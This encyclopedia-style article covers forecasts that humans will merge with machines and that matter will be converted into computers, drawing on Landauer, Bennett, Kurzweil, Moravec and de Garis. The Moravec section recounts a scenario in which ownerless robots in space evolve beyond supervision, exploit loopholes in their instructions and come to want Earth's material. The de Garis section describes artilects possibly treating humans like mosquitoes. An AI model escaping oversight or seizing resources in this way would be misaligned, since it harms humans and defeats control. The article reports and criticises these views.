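# Predictions that humans will merge with machines and turn matter into computers

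## What it means for matter to compute

Some futurists predict that humans will merge with their machines and that the resulting intelligence will reorganise matter into computers, down to the scale of single atoms and perhaps smaller. The best known is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that human brains will join with machine intelligence so that one mind runs on both. He expects this around 2045, in a period he calls the Singularity, when machine intelligence vastly exceeds all human intelligence. He divides the history of the universe into six "epochs" and places the conversion of matter in the last. Critics say such forecasts extrapolate from a few decades of progress in electronics beyond what known physics and engineering support.

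Much of the dispute is about how much heat a computation gives off, how small a computer's parts can get, how long a signal takes to cross it, and how many more times the power of computers can double. These are questions about physics because a computer is a physical object.

### Bits and operations

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between two values usually written 0 and 1. Every bit has to be stored in a physical state. A memory chip stores it as the presence or absence of electric charge in a tiny cell, a magnetic disk as the direction in which a patch of metal is magnetised, and a punched card as a hole or no hole. An operation is one elementary logical step, such as flipping a bit. Physically, it is a change from one of these states to the other, as when charge flows into or out of a cell or a patch's magnetisation reverses. A computation is a long series of such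 changes, organised so that the final state encodes an answer.

Every change of state involves energy, and the available energy limits how fast changes can happen. Norman Margolus, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), points out that a finite system with finite energy has only a finite set of distinct states and moves between them at a finite rate, which the Margolus-Levitin bound quantifies. The parts also take up room, which is the first limit Anders Sandberg lists in a study of planet-sized computers. And no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. In a processor that takes three billion steps a second, a signal can travel at most 10 centimetres per step. A message would take about 42 thousandths of a second to cross a computer as wide as the Earth, and the processor could take more than 100 million steps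 in that time.

There are two ways to get more computing out of matter. Outward growth uses more matter, which lengthens signal delays. Inward growth uses finer structures, which shortens the delays but packs the sources of heat closer together.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Rolf Landauer, who worked at IBM, asked in his 1961 paper *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* how fast and compact physics ultimately allows computers to be. He pictured a bit as a particle in one of two valleys separated by a hill. The particle represents 0 in the left valley and 1 in the right. Setting the bit to 1 regardless of its previous value is erasure, because afterwards nobody can tell from the bit what that value was.

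Someone who knows where the particle is can carry out the instruction without losing any energy. If the particle is already on the right, there is nothing to do. If it is on the left, a push takes it up the hill, and careful braking on the way down recovers all the energy used in the climb. But a computer applies the same push whatever the data are, and without friction no single push works in both cases. The laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse, so a frictionless erasure would also have to be possible backwards. A particle would then start from rest at one spot, under the same force each time, and end up sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. That is impossible, because the starting point and the force determine the path. The particle must therefore lose energy to its surroundings as it settles into the right-hand valley, and energy lost in this way is heat.

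How much heat follows from counting states. Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many arrangements are open to a system. Before the erasure the particle may be in either valley and afterwards in only one, so the number of possible states halves and the entropy of the bit falls by k ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, which converts temperature into energy, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The total entropy of a closed system cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the bit loses, and at temperature T that means a quantity of heat of at least

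E = kT ln 2

This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room. A computer working at the limit could erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per second on one watt, and a colder computer could erase more. Landauer added that his reasoning did not guarantee that anyone could reach the minimum.

What costs heat here is the loss of information, and many operations lose none. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Anyone who sees the output knows the input, so two possible states remain two possible states and the argument above sets no minimum. AND takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1. An output of 1 reveals the inputs, but an output of 0 could have come from 0 and 0, from 0 and 1, or from 1 and 0. With random inputs, two bits of information go in and on average only 0.81 of a bit comes out. The missing 1.19 bits must show up as heat,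 at least 0.82 kT of it. (Landauer worked through a three-bit example that loses the same amount and printed the minimum as 1.18 kT. That figure is the loss in bits, before the multiplication by ln 2.)

Landauer (1994) recalled in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding* that in the 1950s it seemed natural to assume every logical step required about kT of energy, to lift the signal above the thermal noise. "All of the first answers have been misleading," he wrote of the field. The notebook page *Landauer's Principle* (2016) describes the principle itself as "somewhat disputed".

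Working machines release far more heat than the limit, and the two-valley model helps to explain why. To switch the bit, a machine tilts the landscape so that one valley lies lower than the other by an energy 2Δ, and the particle gives up that energy as heat. Random thermal motion also occasionally throws a particle over the hill. In Landauer's model, the number of switchings that fit into the lifetime of a stored bit is cosh(Δ/kT). If each switching releases 2 kT, that number is one or two, which is too few to be useful. At 40 kT, nearly sixty times the Landauer limit, it is about 240 million. Both reliability and speed require releasing more heat. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, adds that electronic computers use energy to hold memory cells in one of two stable states and to keep signals uniform and in step.

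### Computing without erasure

Landauer noticed a way round his limit in the 1961 paper itself, and dismissed it. Take three bits, p, q and r. Leave p and q alone, and flip r only when p and q are both 1. If r starts at 0, it ends up as p AND q. Yet no information has gone, because p and q are still there, and applying the same rule again puts r back as it was. (The physicist Tommaso Toffoli introduced this device afresh in 1981, and engineers now call it the Toffoli gate.)

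Landauer objected that each AND of this kind needs a fresh 0 to start from and leaves extra bits behind, so a long program fills the memory with unneeded intermediate results. Setting out a long row of zeros beforehand is itself erasure, so the heat would merely move from running the program to loading it. He concluded that such a machine was not a useful computer in the ordinary sense.

Charles Bennett, also at IBM, answered this twelve years later in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), which showed that a general-purpose computer can be reversible at every step and still carry out any computation. The machine first runs forward and keeps a record of everything it does. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which destroys no information. Finally, it runs the computation backwards, and undoing each step removes that step's entry from the record. Bennett explains that this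 works because the record is redundant with the machine that produced it, whereas a tape of random data could not be cleared this way. At the end, the memory holds the input and the answer, and the rest of it is blank again.

This method takes roughly twice as many steps and needs temporary storage for the record. Erasing inputs or answers later still gives off heat, but the individual steps no longer have to. Landauer came to accept this view, and in *Information Is Physical* (1991) he told physicists that a computer has no unavoidable energy requirement per step.

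Reversible computing is computing that erases no information, so in principle it escapes the Landauer limit. Models by Toffoli and the MIT computer scientist Edward Fredkin compute at a finite speed with no heat and no errors, but they assume idealised parts. Real parts rub, leak and go wrong, and correcting a random error means erasing the information about what the error was.

### Sizes, powers of ten and doublings

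The numbers in this subject are too large and too small for ordinary notation. 10^3 is a 1 followed by three zeros, a thousand, and 10^-3 is a thousandth. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, so 10^20 is not twice 10^10 but ten billion times as much. Lengths run down a ladder like this:

| Structure | Approximate width in metres | Machines with parts of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor, the switch on a chip | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | Present-day computers |
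| Atom | 10^-10 | Molecular nanotechnology: proposed building by placing atoms or molecules one at a time |
| Nothing stable that engineers know how to use | 10^-12 | Picotechnology (proposed) |
| Atomic nucleus | 10^-15, several times more for heavy elements | Femtotechnology (proposed) |

The steps down in size are uneven. A transistor is a few hundred times wider than an atom, but an atom is 100,000 times wider than its nucleus. Since volume goes with the cube of width, a nucleus fills only about one part in 10^15 of its atom. Forecasts that stop at the scale of atoms therefore differ greatly from those that go below it.

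Some evidence supports the upper part of the ladder. Landauer cited genetic material as proof that storage can be extremely compact, at least if the user gives up speed and quick access to any given item. He also held that the position of a single particle can store a bit at room temperature if the barrier is several electronvolts high, about the energy of a strong chemical bond.

Suppose a computer performs 1,000 operations per second and its successors double that speed every two years. Ten doublings multiply the speed by 1,024, or about three powers of ten, so it reaches about a million operations per second after 20 years, a billion after 40 and a trillion after 60. A forecast that needs thirty more powers of ten needs about a hundred doublings. These take 200 years at this pace, or 100 years if the speed doubles every year, provided growth doesn't stall.

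### Where the two ideas came from

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called this prospect the "technological singularity", meaning a point past which people's existing models of the future stop working. He expected the means to create superhuman intelligence to exist within thirty years. One of the routes he listed was a link between person and computer so close that the user would count as superhumanly intelligent, which is an early version of the idea that humans will merge with machines.

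Neither man's argument required an unusual kind of matter. The idea of such matter came from the MIT group in which Fredkin, Toffoli, Margolus and Bennett worked on the physics of computing. They studied cellular automata, grids of simple cells in which each cell repeatedly updates its state based on its neighbours' states. Physical influences also pass from neighbour to neighbour, so Margolus (1993) concluded in *CAM-8* that only machines that copy this locality can compute as densely as physics allows.

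In 1991 Toffoli and Margolus gave the name "programmable matter" to a type of computing medium. *Computing by Programmable Particles* (Daymude, Hinnenthal and colleagues, 2019) restates their definition as simple, identical nodes that users can assemble into lumps of any size, reconfigure into regular structures, control interactively and observe in real time. The phrase has since come to refer more to materials that change shape on command. Bourgeois, Piranda and colleagues, in *Programmable matter as a cyber-physical conjugation*, note that Toffoli meant matter as a resource for computing.

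The group also built hardware. CAM-8, which Toffoli (2020) describes in *Curriculum Vitae* as embodying the concept, received about $2.8 million from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and first ran in 1992. It was made of ordinary memory chips, far larger than atomic scale. According to Margolus's 1998 chapter *Crystalline Computation*, it was a thousand times more cost-effective than conventional supercomputers for the simulations it suited, but researchers mostly kept using the supercomputers, which had familiar software and good support.

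In the same chapter, Margolus expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future to be crystals of identical reversible elements. Ordinary logic produces heat when it erases bits, and a solid block of it soon overheats because a block twice as wide has eight times as many heat sources but only four times the surface for cooling. With reversible elements the size of molecules, he wrote, a small chunk of this "computeronium" would outdo all the computers then in the world combined.

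The word "computronium" appeared in the title of a Science News feature, *Computronium* (1990), in February of that year, though reference works usually date it to 1991. Futurists soon gave it a wider sense. When a member of a mailing list asked about "computronium" as a name for optimised computing matter, Eugene Leitl (1998) replied with the passage from Margolus. The word now means matter arranged to compute as well as physics or engineering allows, whatever the design. In the strictest version every atom does useful work, and the physicist Suzanne Gildert titled her piece *Why “Computronium” is really “Unobtanium”*, after the engineers' joke name for a material that nobody can get.

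### Four positions

Kurzweil holds that humans will merge with their machines and that the resulting intelligence will then spread through matter, inward and outward. Other forecasters, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, expect machines to succeed humans as the leading intelligence. Physicists such as Seth Lloyd calculate how much computing the laws of nature would allow a given amount of matter to do, but they don't promise that anyone can build such a device. Critics say these forecasts treat a trend as a law and assume we know how to build something because nothing is known to forbid it.

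## Kurzweil's forecast of merger followed by intelligent matter

Ray Kurzweil, who developed the first machine that read print aloud to blind people, began charting the progress of technology because an invention has to suit the world that exists when it is finished, several years after the work starts. He used the charts to derive the law of accelerating returns, his claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next.

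Kurzweil predicts that humans will merge with machines by about 2045 and then turn matter into computers, first in the solar system and later beyond it. He outlined this forecast in a 2002 talk, *The Intelligent Universe*, and made the full argument in a 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. The sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, came out in 2024.

### The six epochs

In The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of the 2005 book, Kurzweil divides the history of the universe by what carries its information. In the four epochs so far, the carriers have been atoms and molecules, then DNA, then patterns in animals' brains, and then the designs of human hardware and software. In the fifth, technology absorbs the methods of biology, including human intelligence. This merger begins the Singularity. In the sixth, which he calls the universe waking up, the resulting intelligence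 spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy "to provide an optimal level of computation".

In Kurzweil's account, each epoch produces a new way of handling information, which brings about the next epoch faster. He told his 2002 audience that DNA took billions of years to appear. DNA then provided a way to record the results of evolution, and the basic body plans of animals followed within tens of millions of years. *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands of years, stone tools and the wheel took tens of thousands, and the printing press spread in about a century. He sees this as a single accelerating process in which technology continues biological evolution.

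The first four epochs are history and the last two are predictions. The history shows that new carriers of information have appeared before and that change sped up afterwards, but not that the makers of the next carrier will become part of it. Bacteria, for example, did not become brains, and they still exist. Kurzweil bases his claim that humans will be part of the next step on a series of engineering forecasts.

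### How the merger would happen

The merger starts with understanding the brain. Kurzweil estimates that reproducing what one human brain does takes about 10^16 calculations per second (cps), which are roughly the same as operations per second. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020, with the software following about ten years later. The software would take longer because researchers would first have to see how the brain works in detail. For this he counted on nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell with parts measured in nanometres. During the 2020s they would travel through the capillaries, the brain's finest blood vessels, and scan it from inside. He expected detailed models of every brain region by the late 2020s, and a machine that passes the Turing test by 2029. (In that test, a judge who converses with a person and a machine has to tell which is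 which. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet on the date with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.)

Kurzweil predicts that from about 2030 nanobots would also change what the brain does. Billions of them would sit in the capillaries, close to the connections between neurons, where they could detect a neuron firing, make it fire or stop it from firing. He cites "neuron transistors" from Germany's Max Planck Institute as evidence that electronics can do this without touching the cell. Researchers there used them to control the movements of a living leech from a personal computer. That supports a two-way link with a few cells in a simple animal, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a robot that does the same from inside a human capillary.

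One of the nanobots' two main uses would be virtual reality. They would replace the signals from the eyes, ears and skin with signals from a simulated place. They would also intercept the brain's commands to the muscles, so that a simulated arm moved instead of the real one. When a person wanted ordinary reality, the nanobots would do nothing.

The other use of nanobots is to merge the brain with machines. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, all of them slow by electronic standards. Nanobots in radio contact with one another could connect neurons that have no biological link, silence existing connections, or connect the brain to a computer outside the skull. Kurzweil prefers them to surgical implants because they would arrive through the bloodstream, take new software and leave on command. They could also be in billions of places in the brain at once, while an implant reaches only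 one or a few.

In Kurzweil's more recent accounts, the computer outside the brain matters most. The neocortex is the brain's folded outer layer, which handles perception, planning and most conscious thought. In an article for Fortune, he writes that people will supplement their own neocortex with much faster digital models of it in the cloud (remote data centres), so that thinking becomes a hybrid of the two. He told Science Friday, a radio programme, that the brain's size keeps it from getting smarter, and a data centre does not have to fit inside a skull. He told Jefferson Public Radio (2025) that "it's all going to be the same thing" after the merger. People who look something up on a phone know that the answer came from the phone, but they would no longer be able to tell whether an answer came from the computer or their own brain.

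Once the two are joined, the biological part stays at about 10^16 calculations per second, while Kurzweil assumes the machine part at least doubles every year. If the machine part starts at 1 per cent of the brain's capacity, it is larger than the brain after seven doublings and about ten million times larger after thirty. He expects people to be more nonbiological than biological by the 2030s, and the nonbiological part to be billions of times more capable by the 2040s. The change would be gradual, so nobody would have to decide on a particular day to stop being biological. He also expects that by the late 2030s it will be possible to scan a brain and run a copy of it on a computer, but he doesn't think most people will make the change that way.

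### Why he still calls the result human

Kurzweil insists that a mind of this kind would be human because it would grow out of human civilisation and partly out of the study of human brains. His other reason is that he defines humanity as the species that, in the words of *The Six Epochs*, "inherently seeks to extend its physical and mental reach beyond current limitations". In an invented conversation in the 2005 book, an environmentalist named Bill objects that replacing the whole body and brain leaves no human being. Kurzweil replies that people already have artificial parts, and asks Bill where he would draw the line.

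Kurzweil still argues this way. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), he says that people have already put language inside a machine and that this is "a way of us expanding who we are". In The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a reviewer of the 2024 book observes that Kurzweil only ever saw a thinking machine as a milestone on the way to humans merging with machines.

This is partly a choice of words. If being human means coming from human civilisation and pushing past limits, then a mind with no biological parts qualifies, and so would a machine that had never been joined to a person. Moravec expects robots of the 2040s to learn human skills and share human values, and he calls them humanity's "evolutionary heirs". Kurzweil's definition would let him call the same robots human. The factual disagreement is about whether people now alive will be continuous with these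 minds or remain separate from them.

Kurzweil expects the new intelligence to look after people who refuse to merge, and writes that it will appear to them as a devoted servant. This would take few of its resources, because by his estimate all life on Earth accounts for less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system. He compares this to the protection of the rainforest. Molly, another of his invented characters, answers that this is just what she was afraid of. Her worry is fair, because the intelligence might not protect these people even if it could do so easily.

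### How he arrives at 2045

Kurzweil based his date for the Singularity on how much computing power the world would buy each year. In 2005, he predicted that $1,000 would buy about 10^17 calculations per second (cps) in the early 2030s. The world would by then be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines would add 10^26 cps. That equals his estimate for all living human brains, ten billion of them at 10^16 cps each. He does not call this the Singularity, because machines that only match human brains would not yet have expanded intelligence very much. He set the date at 2045 because he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 cps by the mid-2040s, which would give a year's new machines a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

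*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of Kurzweil's argument by the research group AI Impacts, finds that the argument rests largely on extrapolating hardware and on a guess, the factor of a billion, about how much computing it takes to disrupt society. A factor of a thousand would make the predicted date earlier and a trillion would make it later, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer any of the three.

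The date also depends on growth speeding up. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 cps takes thirty doublings, and Kurzweil allows about thirteen years for them, which is more than two doublings a year. At one doubling a year, it would take until the early 2060s. He expects the faster pace because cheaper computing attracts more investment, which shortens the time to the next doubling. The later discussion of growth curves covers whether the record supports this.

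### What he has kept and what has moved

Kurzweil has not changed his two best-known dates. In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book, he kept 2029 for the Turing test, though he thought a machine would probably pass it sooner, and said of 2045, "I'm sticking with that prediction." In September 2026, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, on the Hungarian site itmania.hu, reported that he still held to both.

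The change Kurzweil predicts for 2045 now sounds smaller. PC Gamer reports from an interview that he expects intelligence to grow a millionfold by then, with the help of nanobots. In 2005 his figure was a billion. The two numbers probably measure different things, since the older one compares a year's new machines with all human brains and the newer one seems to describe how far people's own intelligence will expand.

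Kurzweil expected nanobots in the brain's capillaries during the 2020s, but none has yet entered a human brain. In his later article for Fortune, he describes the 2020s as a decade of discoveries in drugs and nutrition, made largely with the help of AI, that would keep people alive long enough for more radical treatments. By around 2030, the most diligent would reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to a person's remaining life expectancy every year. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports the same date from the 2024 book, while a more recent statement, collected on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, gives around 2032. The timing matters to the larger forecast because people who are old today can merge with machines only if they live to see the technology.

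In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a Palo Alto start-up that is trying to connect brains to computers without surgery. According to Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, the user would inhale electrically charged nanoparticles through the nose. A cap containing magnetic coils would then use the particles to read the activity of neurons or stimulate them. The company has raised $27 million and done some experiments on mice, but the cap it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up. Kurzweil said the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain. Even if the system succeeds, it will be much simpler than the nanobots he described in 2005, which were to carry their own software and communicate with one another. The Subsense particles would be controlled by the cap.

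### Growing inward and outward

The second part of the forecast concerns how intelligence would grow after the merger, when it is mostly machine. In 2002 Kurzweil asked, "Does it grow in or does it grow out?", meaning whether it would gain capacity through finer structures or through more matter.

Computing already grows both inward and outward. Kurzweil noted in 2005 that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which is inward growth. The number of chips, which measures outward growth, rose by about 8.3 per cent a year, doubling in a little under nine years. Most of the growth in computing therefore came from inward growth. He expects this to continue through three-dimensional circuits built from molecules, until engineers organise matter "down to the atomic level", as he said in a 2003 interview, *The technology of universal intelligence*. He thought then that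 efficient molecular computers were about twelve years away, but they have not yet been built.

As inward growth nears its limit, further growth has to be outward. The table lists the capacities Kurzweil uses and the dates he gave for them in 2005.

| What does the computing | Calculations per second | When he expects it |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 10^16 | Today |
| All human brains | 10^26 | Today |
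| A kilogram of well-organised matter that stays cool | 10^42 | About 2080, for $1,000 |
| A kilogram at the limit Seth Lloyd calculated | 5 × 10^50 | No date |
| One two-thousandth of the solar system's mass, staying cool | 10^69 | About 2100 |
| The whole solar system at the limit | 10^80 | Early 22nd century |
| The whole universe | 10^90 | Before 2200, if there is a way round the speed of light |

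Kurzweil gets the figure of 10^42 from the natural activity of the atoms in a rock. He grants that a computer at Lloyd's limit would have to turn all its mass into energy, as in a thermonuclear explosion, without bursting its container. He expects engineers to end up somewhere between the two figures.

By "saturating" the solar system, Kurzweil means using its matter and energy for computation about as well as physics allows. In 2002 he predicted this for the 22nd century, and by 2005 he had narrowed it to the early part of that century. The matter he needs for 2100 is one two-thousandth of the solar system's mass, or 10^27 kilograms. Because nearly all the solar system's mass is in the Sun, this is, by his own figures, about six times all the matter outside the Sun other than hydrogen and helium. The builders would have to make computers out of those two gases, convert them into heavier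 elements, or mine the Sun, which he says is "ultimately" available.

Kurzweil reaches 10^69 cps by extending his growth curve until $1,000 buys 10^60 cps in 2100. Since no kilogram can exceed 5 × 10^50 cps, that $1,000 would have to pay for at least two million tonnes of matter, all of it computing at the physical limit. By this stage the curve describes how cheaply someone can take apart planets and rebuild them, and a record of falling chip prices is weak evidence about that. Kurzweil would reply that, with full nanotechnology, computing devices could reproduce and rapidly convert the matter around them, as he writes.

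The same devices would carry the expansion to other stars, and Kurzweil sees no reason to send people. Swarms of nanobots could travel at close to the speed of light, build copies of themselves from whatever they found on arrival, and receive further software by transmission from home. Because no such expansion is visible elsewhere, he thinks humanity is probably the first civilisation to get this far.

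### The argument that each level will find the next

Kurzweil acknowledges that no engineer today knows how to do any of this, but he expects far greater intelligences to attempt the late steps. A civilisation that had reached 10^42 cps per kilogram, he writes, would use its intelligence to work out how to reach 10^43, then 10^44, and so on until it came very close to the ultimate limits. On his argument, whether computers can be built from subatomic particles depends on what an intelligence trillions of trillions of times greater than ours could do, rather than on what humans can do now.

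This argument is better than it may sound, because people do judge future tasks by the tools they have now. In 1990, according to Kurzweil, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. The speed of the work then doubled every year, and most of the genome was transcribed in the last year of the project. Computer design also sped up. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, but by 2002 they were setting a few high-level parameters and leaving twelve levels of intermediate design to software. In cases like these, the fact that nobody knew how to do something turned out to be a poor guide to what people could do twenty years later.

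But everyone knew that sequencing the genome was possible and argued only about how long it would take. Greater intelligence can help find a way to do something only if physics allows it. Kurzweil accepts this when he writes that a future intelligence will probably master subatomic computing "if it's at all possible to do". He therefore answers the objection that the engineering is too hard, but not the objection that such computing is physically impossible.

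The forecast also assumes that each gain in intelligence outweighs the added difficulty of the next step. If ten times the computing power makes a civilisation twice as good at finding improvements, and the next improvement is five times as hard to find, progress slows at every level and may stall well short of the limit. The history of chips includes many successful steps in a row, but it covers only a small part of the distance from today's machines to 10^42 cps per kilogram, and none of the distance beyond.

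### What he treats as speculation

Kurzweil calls two of his ideas speculative, computing below the scale of atoms and getting around the speed of light, and says his 2045 forecast relies on neither. Proof that subatomic machines are impossible would not change the date, because the forecast only requires $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second in 2045. That is sixteen powers of ten below what he thinks a kilogram of ordinary atoms could do.

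Kurzweil was bolder about subatomic machines in his 2002 talk. He said it would become feasible to work with "some of the really fine forces, such as strings and quarks", although he expected this to be a barrier that pushed growth outward. Three years later he wrote that nobody understood matter at these scales well enough even to propose a way of computing with it. The field still had no counterpart to *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book in which Eric Drexler laid the foundations of nanotechnology. Kurzweil also printed an exchange in which Drexler was pessimistic about the idea. He replied that he had pencilled Drexler in to solve the problem in 2072, and he still thought it likely that a future intelligence would manage it.

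The speed of light matters more to Kurzweil because it determines how long the last epoch takes. In 2005 he pointed to measurements from an ancient natural nuclear reactor in West Africa, which suggested that a constant of physics, and with it the speed of light, had changed by a few parts in a hundred million over two billion years. He said the result needed careful checking, but reasoned that if it held up, engineers could amplify the small natural effect, as they have done with others. He also discussed wormholes, hypothetical shortcuts through space. Here he again relies on the argument from greater intelligence, where physics supports it least.

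Kurzweil wrote that if he had to bet, he would bet that there is a way around the limit and that people will use it within a couple of hundred years. Intelligence could then fill the universe before 2200. Otherwise, filling it would take billions of years. In either case, he expects the exponential growth of computing to "hit a wall during the twenty-second century".

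## Forecasts in which machines replace humans instead of merging with them

The futurists Hans Moravec, Hugo de Garis and John Smart agree with Kurzweil that intelligence will pack more and more computing into less and less space, but they disagree with him about what will happen to people. None of them builds the forecast around people merging with machines.

### Moravec's robot heirs

Moravec worked on robots at Carnegie Mellon University. He told the science writer Charles Platt that he had spent most of the 1970s teaching a robot to cross a room, and that by 1979 it could travel 90 feet in five hours, succeeding three times out of four. According to Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec plotted computing power over time in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and compared it with an estimate for biological brains. He extended the curve to predict machines as capable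 as people by about 2040.

Moravec argued in his essay *After Life* that knowledge already passes between people without genes but still needs brains that genes build. Once machines can hold all of it, he argued, culture will no longer need biology, and each generation of machines can design a smarter one. A summary of Moravec's *Robot* (1999) calls these machines "children of our minds" and adds that many people will choose to become "ex humans" by moving into computers.

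In the account Moravec gave to Platt in *Superhumanism* (1995), the handover to machines begins comfortably for humans. Robots do every job better than people, and a tax on automated companies pays everyone a pension from birth. The companies move some of their work to the asteroid belt, which has plenty of ore and sunlight and no regulators. Then one of them goes bankrupt, and its division in space keeps operating without an owner. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". It evolves faster than the supervised machines on Earth, and eventually it wants the planet's material.

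Platt objected that companies run by robots would look for loopholes in their instructions, and that the arrangement seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and he said that writing the laws for these machines would be the most important thing humanity ever does. He therefore considers the escape a likely failure of law, which better law might prevent. He gave his overall projection a probability of at least 50 per cent, but admitted that he had once expected machines to match humans by the mid-1980s.

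### Why competition favours denser computing

Kurzweil predicts that intelligence will spread through matter because people want to extend their reach, while Moravec predicts that robots will spread through it because those that don't will be outcompeted. Moravec (1997) explains in *The Senses Have no Future* that robots at the edge of the expansion can grow by taking raw material that nobody owns. Robots behind the edge have neighbours on all sides, so they can only grow by making better use of the matter they already have. They turn their inert parts, then their limbs and sense organs, into computing elements, and then shrink the elements so that more fit and each works faster.

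A robot gains more from the extra thinking power than it uses to create it. A robot that understands matter better can take a neighbour's territory by force or threat, and one that understands minds better can win the neighbour over. It can also design the next improvement sooner. Eventually the conversion of matter into computers spreads faster than the robots can travel, and the whole becomes "a bubble of Mind expanding at near lightspeed", with Earth inside it.

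In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec estimates that a human brain could be stored in 10^15 bits, and a person with a body and surroundings in 10^18. He calculates that if every hundred atoms in the solar system held one bit, there would be space for 10^36 such people.

This argument doesn't depend on what any particular robot wants, so it is hard to rebut by saying that wise machines would behave differently. Wise machines that stopped improving would lose their territory to others. But the argument does assume that nobody enforces rules on the competitors. Moravec told Platt that robots would seldom go to war, because fighting wastes energy and a third party can consume the remains. Those same risks would give robots a reason to agree on borders and enforce them, and behind a secure border they would face much less pressure to convert everything into computers.

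### Why a human-shaped mind would be trimmed away

Moravec thinks people could enter this world by replacing a failing brain with electronics bit by bit, but he doubts that they could remain human for long once there.

Hans Moravec argues that a human mind needs a sense of having a body. People who float in a dark, silent tank of warm salt water begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours, he writes, because the mind turns up its amplification in search of a signal. A mind moved into a computer would therefore need a simulated body in a simulated place, which he estimates would take a thousand times as much storage as the mind itself.

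The simulation also slows the mind down. Moravec contrasts this mind with a chess program, which works directly on a compact mathematical description of the position and doesn't represent a board or wooden pieces. A human mind dealing with other programs would have to see them as animals or demons, and accounting entries as coins. The computer would spend effort turning data into a scene, and the mind would then spend more effort turning the scene back into abstract ideas. Moravec writes that a human among minds built for the work would be as clumsy as a deep-sea diver among acrobatic dolphins.

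In Moravec's scenario, every mind has to earn its storage and computing time, so people first give up the full simulation and keep only the details they notice. They are still slower than their competitors, so they replace some of their inner mental processes with programs bought from the AIs. After enough purchases, their thinking retains no trace of the body. Moravec calls the result wonderful in its clarity, but says that it "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

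The weak point in Moravec's argument is the assumption that everyone has to earn a living. By his numbers, an untrimmed human would take up one part in 10^36 of the solar system's potential storage, so a tiny inheritance would support one indefinitely. So would the pensions he describes for the first stage. Humans are trimmed away only if the stronger minds stop respecting weaker minds' property. Moravec expects this to happen but does not show that it would.

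This argument is also hard to reconcile with his optimism. He told Platt that the robots would keep many of our values and take enough interest in us as their ancestors to recreate human history in simulation. But if competition removes the sense of having a body because maintaining it uses too many resources, it should also remove any value that uses too many. An interest in history might survive because it needs few resources, but generosity towards people who own useful matter would mean giving up a lot of them.

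### Cosmists and terrans

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains, expects people to fight over whether to create their successors. In *The Artilect War*, drafted in 2001 and published in 2005, he calls these successors "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and expects them to be trillions of trillions of times more capable than humans. "Cosmists" want to build artilects and think it would be a cosmic tragedy not to. "Terrans" want to stop the Cosmists, because nobody could be sure that artilects wouldn't treat people the way people treat mosquitoes.

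De Garis considers himself a cosmist at heart. He imagines a visitor who came to Earth three billion years ago and altered the bacteria so that they could never evolve into larger creatures, leaving the world without plants, animals or Beethoven. He thinks that would have been a tragedy, even though the larger creatures went on to eat bacteria in enormous numbers, and he suspects that humans are now in the bacteria's position. He still wrote the book to warn the public, because he also believes the quarrel will lead to a war in the second half of this century that kills billions. His second wife's mother died at Auschwitz, and he is horrified by the thought of history blaming him for such a war.

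His evidence for the war is thin. He estimates billions of deaths by extending a graph of deaths in major wars from Napoleon's time onwards, though no war since World War II has been as deadly. He also reports that votes at his lectures split roughly evenly between terrans and cosmists, when he had expected nine terrans for every cosmist. People who attend lectures on godlike machines don't represent the public well. But the votes do suggest that some people would knowingly accept a risk of human extinction, which is the part of his story readers are most likely to doubt.

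De Garis later called supporters of merger "cyborgists". He thinks they are naive to see it as a way out of this conflict, because it would keep the peace only if all of humanity changed at the same speed. He also argues that a grain of sugar could in principle hold trillions of times the computing capacity of a brain. If a mother had such a grain added to her baby's brain, the child would spend only about a trillionth of its capacity on human thoughts. De Garis says that she would in effect have killed her baby, and that terrans would hate cyborgs as much as artilects. He thinks merger might make the conflict worse, because terrans would grow more paranoid if they could not easily tell a cyborg from a human at a distance.

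### Why de Garis expects intelligence to move into particles

De Garis also argues that small machines outperform large ones at every scale. If engineers could build with parts a million times smaller than those of nanotechnology, a million times as many would fit along each side of a cube, so the cube would hold 10^18 times as many. Signals between neighbouring parts would travel a millionth of the distance, so each part could work a million times faster. The cube could therefore perform 10^24 (a trillion trillion) times as many operations per second.

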